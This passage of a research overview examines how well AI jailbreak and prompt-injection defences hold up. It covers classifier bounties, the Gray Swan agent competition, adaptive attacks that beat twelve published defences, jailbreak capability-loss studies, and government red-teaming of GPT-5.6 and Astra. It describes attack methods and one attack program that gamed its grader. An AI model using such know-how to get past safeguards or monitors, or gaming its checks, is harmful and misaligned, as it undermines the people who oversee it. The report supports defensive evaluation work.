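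For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two work better together than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

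Cunningham and colleagues offered people rewards to attack all four designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
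|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the original design got all eight questions answered, and the people who found those four reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One jailbreak against the exchange classifier also got all eight answered, but it took 100 hours. Nobody got the final system to answer all eight in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The final system costs about 40 times less to run than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

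The same post describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38 percentage points from the sample of 5,000 conversations as the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a later implementation of the original design on live traffic, where it refused 0.073%. Compared with that figure, the drop is a little under a third. Both intermediate designs also refused less live traffic than the final one.

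The poster abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives different results because it covers the design with a small classifier and a larger one, while the abstract in the conference proceedings covers the final system. The poster abstract reports a 5.4-fold cost reduction, a 0.036% refusal rate and more than 560,000 attack queries. It also reports that no attack got full answers to all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, using substantial effort and automated tools. Researchers have since published other automated attacks on Anthropic's classifiers.

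The table is good evidence that the final system uses much less compute, but weaker evidence that it is more secure. If it were as easy to break as the design before it, attackers would find 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none almost half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards between the tests, replaced four of the eight questions and began showing participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The designs protected different Claude models too, although Cunningham and colleagues think the classifier matters much more than the model behind it.

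### The Gray Swan competition

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, databases and shopping sites. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts in four weeks, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the event.

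The organisers built 44 simulated jobs and gave them to 22 models, without telling participants which model they were attacking. In one job, an assistant with access to medical records had to keep each patient's data private. In another, a shopping assistant had information showing that its customer was 14 and was not supposed to buy him a gun. Automated judges decided whether an attack had worked, and participants could appeal to experts at the UK institute.

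Every model broke every type of rule at least once. Participants succeeded in 12.7% of sessions overall. The totals imply a lower success rate of 3.4% per attempt, because a session can include several attempts. Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they talked to the agent directly, as a jailbreaker would, and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent would read. Much of the competition therefore measured indirect prompt injection, and the overall rate overstates how often direct attacks by users succeeded.

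Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, and some worked on other tasks with hardly any changes. A less skilled attacker can therefore benefit from an expert's work on a difficult target.

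More capable models were only slightly more resistant to attack. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but its resistance did not improve in proportion. Zou and colleagues concluded that developers can't rely on general progress to solve the problem. Their finding concerns models from early 2025. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 2.3% in Gray Swan's late-2026 results suggests that at least the best models have become more resistant since then, though the test was different.

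Differences in the defenses and the prizes help explain why Gray Swan's participants had sixty-two thousand successes, while no Anthropic bounty or public challenge turned up more than four universal jailbreaks. Gray Swan's agents had to follow rules written for one particular job, whereas Anthropic had trained classifiers on a huge number of examples about a few kinds of weapon. Gray Swan also rewarded the number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model, which gave participants good reason to collect many easy breaks, while Anthropic paid most for one method that worked on everything.

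### Prize money as a lawful motive

People can legally earn money by jailbreaking Claude, and the top reward has risen. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaking the prototype. In May 2025, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The standing programme in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats.

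The pay is poor for most participants. The prototype test paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys, which comes to about $20 per estimated hour of work. The public challenge paid about $15 an hour, counting only the 339 people who passed a level, and four entrants received all of the money. The Gray Swan prizes came to about $86 per participant, or less than 10 cents per attempt.

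A successful expert can earn much more. Anthropic's maximum payment ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign, so the person who spent 100 hours on the exchange classifier would have earned between $250 and $350 an hour if paid the maximum. But nobody can know beforehand whether 100 hours will be enough. People who join anyway may be confident in their skill, or may value the practice, the reputation or the puzzle. The public challenge offers some evidence for such motives, because it opened on 3 February without a prize and Anthropic announced the money two days later. The winners all finished after the announcement, though, so the money may have kept them going.

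The standing programme also has conditions that some people would dislike. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say publicly that they took part, but they may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic decides at its discretion what a report is worth. Someone who jailbreaks models for public recognition gives up most of that recognition by joining, and may prefer to post the method online without payment.

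Approved testers also get free access to a special version of Anthropic's latest model, for testing only, which attracts some people. Cunningham and colleagues did not count anyone whose requests the classifiers refused less than 5% of the time, since these people might have joined for reasons other than testing. They also stopped giving participants general credits for Anthropic's services, partly to prevent misuse.

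### What "none found" can establish

The longer a search goes on without finding a jailbreak, the stronger the evidence that jailbreaks are rare. Roughly, if people search for H hours and find nothing, the true rate is probably no more than three discoveries per H hours. This "rule of three" gives a 95% upper limit and assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a discovery. The prototype test is therefore compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours or so, and the test of the final system with one per 580 hours. The public challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, attackers would still have had a 63% chance of finding none in the 1,736 hours they spent on the final system.

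The total number of hours spent attacking a system means little without some account of who spent them. One person with long experience and good software may achieve more in a week than a hundred beginners, as the experts who broke the two-classifier design outside the bounty seem to have done.

Rewards affect how long people persist and what they look for. In the prototype test, an answer with half the detail earned as much as a complete one, so participants had no reason to add more. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. Anthropic later added 5% to the reward for each answer that reached 75% of full detail, and shifted money from narrow jailbreaks to universal ones.

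The number of answers required for a pass can alone determine whether an experiment reports any universal jailbreaks. Anthropic reported none for the prototype because it required answers to all ten questions. If it had required only seven, it would have had to report nine universal jailbreaks. Neither threshold is obviously right. A novice who needs every step of a procedure could fail because of a single missing answer, while someone with relevant training might need only the two or three answers they couldn't work out alone.

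### How prize hunters differ from criminals

Prize hunters have several advantages over criminals. Anthropic described the prototype's design to them, told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit. It did not ban them for triggering the classifiers hundreds of times, which might have led to an investigation on an ordinary account. Their answers also don't have to work. A participant who knows no chemistry can win if the grader approves the text, but someone who wants to make a weapon has to follow it and may only then discover that it is wrong.

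In other respects, criminals have an easier task than contestants. They can choose their own questions and stop once they have what they need, so they may never need a universal jailbreak. They can switch to another company's model or use a published method, whereas Anthropic pays only for new ones. A state group can assign paid staff to the problem for months, without a contest's one-week deadline.

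The people who take part in these tests also differ from malicious attackers. Anthropic selected its prototype testers partly for their ethics, and bounty participants agree to disclose their methods, so anyone who wants to use or sell a jailbreak they have found has good reason to stay away. The tests show what skilled and mostly law-abiding people can do in a limited time for a known reward, but not how many criminals have the same skill or whether such a criminal could earn more than $35,000 by keeping the method secret.

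## Academic experiments on published defences

Anthropic can pay hundreds of people to attack its classifiers for weeks. University researchers seldom have the money for that, so they usually test their defences on already published jailbreaks. The attack success rates are often close to zero, but they are weak evidence of how a defence would fare against someone who set out to break it.

### Why tests on old attacks mislead

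Testing a defence against a list of known attacks measures the average share of prohibited requests that those attacks get answered. A real attacker needs only one attack that works and can write it after learning how the defence works. The defender should therefore worry about the highest share that any possible attack could get answered, which can be close to 100% even when the average over the list is 1%.

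Researchers often train a defence on known attacks, or adjust it until those attacks stop working, and then test it on similar attacks. The defence can pass by learning what old attacks look like, which does not help it stop new ones.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that published defences have been broken before. For about a decade, researchers published ways to stop small changes to a picture from fooling image-recognition systems, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think testing has since got worse, because researchers who defend language models reuse fixed lists of prompts or briefly run general-purpose attack software without adapting it to the defence. Anthropic's automated test of its revised classifiers had the same weakness.

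*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two studies that compared defences. One tested 19 attacks against nine defences, the other tested nine attacks against nine defences, and neither found a defence that was best in all conditions. The paper also notes that nobody had systematically tested defences in combination, which is how companies normally use them.

### Twelve defences, tested again

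Nasr and colleagues took 12 recent defences and, for each one, chose an attack they thought likely to beat it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They tested only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injection.

Three defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts and tells the model to pay extra attention to them. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material to keep the model focused on the request. Old attacks on these two defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO uses software to search for an instruction that makes known jailbreaks fail. New jailbreaks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

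Another three defences retrain the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ failed in every case they tried. Circuit Breakers, which Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson helped invent, also failed every time on a standard set of harmful requests, such as building weapons and writing phishing emails.

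Four of the defences are filters that run alongside the model. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product. Adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against each of the other three.

The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, something in the material it read must have caused them.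 An attack on one open-weight model protected by MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

Seven of these defences went through the same test with the same models, so their results are comparable. The old attack is one well-known attack that comes with the test.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Old attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Old attack (GPT-5 Mini) | Adaptive attack (GPT-5 Mini) |
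|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The old attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a worthless defence tested against it on that model would have received a perfect score. Under the adaptive attacks, some defences did help a little. PIGuard reduced the attacks' success rate on both models, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini but a considerable one on GPT-5 Mini. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the automated attack's results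 varied greatly between runs.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents by prompt injection. At least one contestant succeeded in every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that software also attempted. The software succeeded in 69% of those 29. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the software had one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software.

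A defence can still slow attackers down. When contestants attacked one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of their attempts succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% with it, so an attacker would need about 250 attempts on average instead of nine. But MELON made no such difference with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting.

These results are strong evidence that the original tests were too easy, but weaker evidence about the best-protected commercial models. Nasr and colleagues work mostly for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of the 12 defences is the classifier system that protects Claude or ChatGPT. The three small filters are much simpler than Anthropic's. The software attacking them also had grey-box access, meaning it received the filter's rating of how suspicious each attempt was. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*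 that an automated attack had got past both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers at low cost.

### Whether a jailbroken model becomes less able

Developers have sometimes been reassured by the idea that a jailbreak makes a model less capable. A model that has to decipher an elaborately disguised request may have less capacity left to answer it.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. To avoid having to judge weapon instructions, they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mainly in biology and school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. The "jailbreak tax" is (U₀ − U) / U₀, where U₀ is the share of questions the original model answers correctly and U is the share of correct answers among those the jailbreak obtains.

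Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks. Some barely reduced a model's accuracy, but one reduced its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. A jailbreak's success in getting answers did not predict whether they were right. The researchers also reworded maths problems so that they seemed to be about subjects such as bombs, which Claude 3.5 Haiku would normally refuse to discuss. Two jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of these problems, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest of which has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. This suggested that the loss of accuracy would still provide protection as models improved. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguises made Claude Opus 4 less accurate, which also seemed reassuring.

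In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss persists in stronger models. The four authors, who work at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks from bounty hunters, British and American government testers, and published research. They applied them to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and also tested Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort.

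The models answered multiple-choice questions from five sets that cover biological knowledge, laboratory procedures and scientific reasoning. The questions are harmless, but many of the jailbreaks came from people attacking safeguards against biological weapons. For each jailbreak j, question set b and model m, the relative loss is

1 − Acc(j, b, m) / Acc₀(b, m),

where Acc is the share of correct answers under the jailbreak and Acc₀ the share without it. A determined attacker would try several ways of getting a good answer, such as asking the model to reason first or to criticise its own work. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, both with and without the jailbreak.

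The accuracies below are averages over the five sets, and the losses are averages of the loss on each set.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Relative loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
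| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Most of the remaining loss in the last row comes from one set of questions, about planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort also did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who jailbreaks the strongest model may therefore, despite the loss, still get better answers than a weaker model gives without a jailbreak.

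Most of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the text of the request. Weaker models often couldn't decode the disguised text, so they couldn't answer the question. Opus 4.5 could read some disguised requests that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced performance more. Performance also tended to fall more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact, although Zhu and colleagues treat that pattern as tentative because they had only five sets to compare.

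In Sharma and colleagues' example of a 50-step project, somebody with fully detailed answers has about an 8% chance of finishing. If a jailbreak reduces the chance of completing each step by the percentage in the table, the chance of finishing falls to about one in seven billion with Haiku 4.5's loss of 33.1%, about one in 700 with a loss of 7.7%, and nearly 3% with a loss of 2%. Multiple-choice scores do not translate into laboratory success this neatly, but the arithmetic shows why a developer might have relied on the loss and why it can no longer do so.

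Zhu and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 2% when they used AISI's automated attack on Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. They also tested 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's current classifiers, using 25 harmful biology prompts, and the classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks. AISI's attack got between 92% and 100% of the prompts through on three protected models, with an accuracy loss below 5%. The next most successful jailbreak got 84% through on two of the models but reduced their accuracy by 10% to 14%, and some of the others that got through reduced it by about a third. The old reassurance that jailbreaks make models much less accurate therefore still holds for some working attacks, but not for the best one.

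Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable, unless they have measured that loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task. This advice is more credible because it weakens an argument that would have helped their employer. Their work does not prove that Nikolić and colleagues were wrong about the models they tested. The jailbreaks that reduced ability the most in the 2025 study used a second AI model to rewrite each request, and Zhu and colleagues included none that need a second model.

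Their multiple-choice format also makes the losses look smaller than they are. In one set, each question has four possible answers, so a model that understood nothing would still get about a quarter right. Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1% on this set, a loss of 33%, or 47% if those lucky guesses are subtracted from both scores. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort only from 2% to 3%, so the stronger model keeps its advantage. In many of the tests, the model also saw the possible answers in plain text, which would help it work out a question it had only half understood, but someone seeking instructions for a weapon has no such list to give it.

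Long tasks may still offer some protection. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals worked as a research agent on 30 biology tasks, searching the web and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question sets. The agent often dropped the disguise partway through, which a real monitor would probably have noticed, but a skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better. The main experiments covered only Claude, though OpenAI has also tested for capability loss.

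### What controlled tests leave out

Xander Davies, who tests safeguards for AISI, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that social media posts make jailbreaking look very easy, while some company papers make it look very hard. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in test conditions, which academic experiments control closely. Zhu and colleagues could isolate the effect of a jailbreak, which prize contests cannot do, by giving one model the same questions with and without it.

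Other researchers can also, in principle, repeat an academic experiment. Nikolić and colleagues, for example, published their test questions. Researchers who study attacks on commercial systems have good reason to publish less. AISI withheld details that could help criminals, as did Zhu and colleagues. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce its attack.

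Large surveys depend on automated graders, which often mistake harmless replies for harmful ones. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) reported that 20 harmful requests written as verse succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models, from 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0% for GPT-5 Nano. The three AI models that graded the replies were also among the 25 tested. They could mark a reply as unsafe just for going along with the request, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that such graders tend to exaggerate harm, but argue that their own were cautious and that the true rates are probably higher. People checked 600 of the roughly 60,000 replies in the wider study and mostly agreed with the graders, which supports the labels but doesn't show that the replies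 would be useful to a criminal.

Nasr and colleagues found another weakness in automated grading. One of their attack programs learned to earn high scores from the grader without breaking the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Many studies also test models without the protections that finished products add. Bisconti and colleagues sent each poem once, with the provider's default settings, and did not examine additional filters. An Anthropic spokesperson said of Claude's layers of protection that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others", according to The Spokesman-Review. If so, the 62% figure may overstate how often the poems would defeat a fully protected model, though AISI's attack shows that a skilled team can get past more than one layer. Cisco, which sells security products and so benefits from such findings, reported in 2026 that long conversations could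 defeat the safeguards of every leading model it tested, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Experimenters rarely risk losing their accounts. Nasr and colleagues allowed their software up to 800 attempts in each scenario, although the typical successful attack in the table above took between 13 and 110. AISI developed its attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that an ordinary account would probably have been banned after the repeated warnings. A criminal would have to succeed before the provider reacted or keep opening new accounts, and none of these experiments measured how much harder that would make the attack.

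## Tests of commercial models by government institutes and contractors

An outsider who attacks a commercial model with all its safeguards running will probably lose the account before learning much. Government testers avoid this by working with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate voluntarily with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and sometimes let them attack safeguards that are not yet in public use. OpenAI also brings in private red-teaming companies. These testers all get information that a criminal wouldn't have, and the developer often decides how much of the results to publish.

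### Two years of tests by the UK institute

AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. It reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers to forbidden requests were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI measures resistance by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its best-known comparison covers two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes because the tester could use a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

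That ratio comes from only two systems. The 10 minutes also exclude the work of first discovering the public weakness, so part of the difference depends on whether someone had already published a suitable attack. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*.

Protection varies by subject. According to the same talk, jailbreaking one model took about five hours for requests on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. AISI adds that models sometimes answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. It explains that developers may build an extra monitor for only one category, and that a category with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying customers. In 2025, then, the best defences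 covered a subject that few criminals ask about, and the defences against requests for help with ordinary crimes were much weaker.

Models' scores on the GPQA science questions were only weakly related to their resistance to attack in AISI's competition with Gray Swan. AISI found an R² of 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to attack, for example when it can interpret a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

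AISI and Davies conclude that resistance depends mainly on how much effort a developer puts into safeguards. The competition data include no measure of effort, so they support only the claim that resistance does not depend mainly on other factors. The evidence that effort matters comes from the institute's own experience, in which it took much longer to break particular companies' systems after they added classifiers.

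### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5

In May 2025 AISI began attacking the biological safeguards that OpenAI was preparing for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes and OpenAI strengthened them in response, with meetings roughly every week until August. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, while others described configuration errors that let harmful material in or out unchecked.

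By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests. On an ordinary account, those warnings would probably have drawn attention and eventually led to a ban.

CAISI found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. This could have let an intruder take over the user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The combination worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The victim would have been the customer, so the result belongs with prompt injection and is little evidence about jailbreaks. Engineers can fix a software flaw quickly once they know about it, but a classifier that misses one disguised request may keep missing similar ones after retraining.

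AISI's methods also became more automated. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its testers used a custom program to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed AI system until the system gave instructions for making a lethal mixture at home.

In spring 2026 the institute tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many turns. In 2025, jailbreaking one model on subjects other than biology had taken only about 10 minutes. The longer time for GPT-5.5 suggests that OpenAI had extended serious protection to cybersecurity, though the models and requests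 were different.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI could not establish whether the final version stopped the attack, because a configuration problem affected the version it needed to check. Although independent evidence shows that the jailbreak worked, the public has none that the updates stopped it. GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT and to software developers.

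### The safeguards on GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models, of which Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the cheapest and fastest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards in unusual detail. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests.)

The first safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. On OpenAI's tests of severe biological requests, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 at 95.8%. The share of harmless questions about advanced biology answered without an unnecessary refusal rose from 91.7% to 98.9%.

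The next layer acts while Sol or Terra is writing. Activation classifiers scan the model's internal calculations for patterns that tend to precede harmful text. When they detect one, the system stops sending the answer to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms that the content is harmful, the answer ends. Otherwise, it resumes. OpenAI reserves this system for higher-risk uses, and Luna doesn't have it.

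Conversations with all three models also go through a two-stage check. A fast classifier first identifies conversations about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. This topical screen does not have to detect harmful intent, so it can be small and need little computing power. It sends the conversations it identifies to a "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to compare replies with a detailed list of threats. The reasoner assigns the reply to a threat category, if any fits, and blocks it if the category is high-risk. A harmful conversation that the topical screen misclassifies as another subject never reaches the reasoner.

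Account enforcement works more slowly. When an account triggers enough warnings, automated systems and sometimes people review its history. OpenAI can then add monitoring, block the account's requests more strictly, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or close the account. A business that builds a product on GPT-5.6 can label each request with an identifier for the customer who sent it, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the whole business.

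OpenAI measured the recall of the two-stage check on a difficult set of examples. Some were borderline cases from real traffic, some came from its investigators, and some were synthetic.

| Recall | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Model's answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

These figures cover the topical screen and the reasoner together, so they don't show which of the two makes more mistakes. They also leave out trained refusal and account bans. OpenAI doesn't report a false-positive rate alongside them.

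If "overall" counts a conversation as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer, the table suggests that the two checks miss many of the same conversations. In cybersecurity, the system misses about 25% of prompts and 20% of answers. If those misses were independent, about 5% of conversations would escape both checks, but the overall figure implies that 19% do. Checking the prompt as well as the answer therefore raises the share of conversations caught by less than one percentage point. The overlap is smaller in biology, where about 5% of conversations escape both checks, compared with the 1% that independent misses would produce. The overlap may be larger in cybersecurity because so much of the work there is dual-use.

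The examples were deliberately hard, so the system would probably catch a larger share of ordinary harmful requests. It would catch a smaller share when an attacker adjusts each attempt after a failure.

OpenAI also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Because this figure includes activity that is only potentially harmful, most of the additional blocks may fall on harmless work, and OpenAI acknowledges the extra friction. Users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

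### Attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI worries more about a jailbreak that keeps working than about one that works once, because a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens to hundreds of steps. If each step has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards and one block ends the attempt, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. With a 99% chance at each step, it rises to 37%. Safeguards that usually fail at any one step can therefore still prevent long attacks, unless the attacker has a method that works almost every time.

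OpenAI ran automated searches to find such methods before anyone else did. The searches included both programs that gradually improve a prompt and models trained by trial and error to write attacks. They used more than 700,000 "A100e" GPU-hours, roughly the work that 1,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, would do in about a month.

OpenAI then tried the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of actions. Without a jailbreak or any blocking, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks. Adding the jailbreak while blocking was still off barely reduced its ability, and it solved 83.0%. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI made further changes, it solved none.

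Even before those changes, the safeguards stopped about seven-eighths of the tasks that the jailbroken model could otherwise have completed. If a typical task took 200 steps and a single block ended it, the jailbreak must have got about 99% of individual steps past the safeguards for the model to complete the remaining eighth. The final 0% applies only to this attack, which OpenAI already had while it was making the changes.

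Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They could read the reasoner's chain of thought, the text in which it works through its decision, and they saw each classifier's verdict immediately. They looked for attacks that worked on several forbidden requests, and OpenAI then checked promising ones on longer tasks. OpenAI reports that by the launch it had dealt with everything they found, but it does not give the number of findings or their severity.

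AISI had similar access, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. Over several rounds, it reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI attacked again. It found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and did not seem to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

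OpenAI writes that it "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks that AISI reported. This is weaker than its statement that it mitigated everything the private teams found. AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. (FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for its own leaderboard.)

OpenAI's main argument was that needing a new jailbreak for step after step would wear attackers down. AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, which weakens that argument more than a collection of single forbidden answers would. They also succeeded after OpenAI's very large automated search, so a search of that size doesn't guarantee that the remaining weaknesses are hard for experts to find. Neither fact shows how long the same experts would have needed without the reasoner's chain of thought, or how many accounts they would have lost.

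### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. A jailbreak of Astra could therefore be worth much more to an attacker than one of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives results for other subjects. Each figure below is the share of jailbreak attempts that the model refused.

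| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
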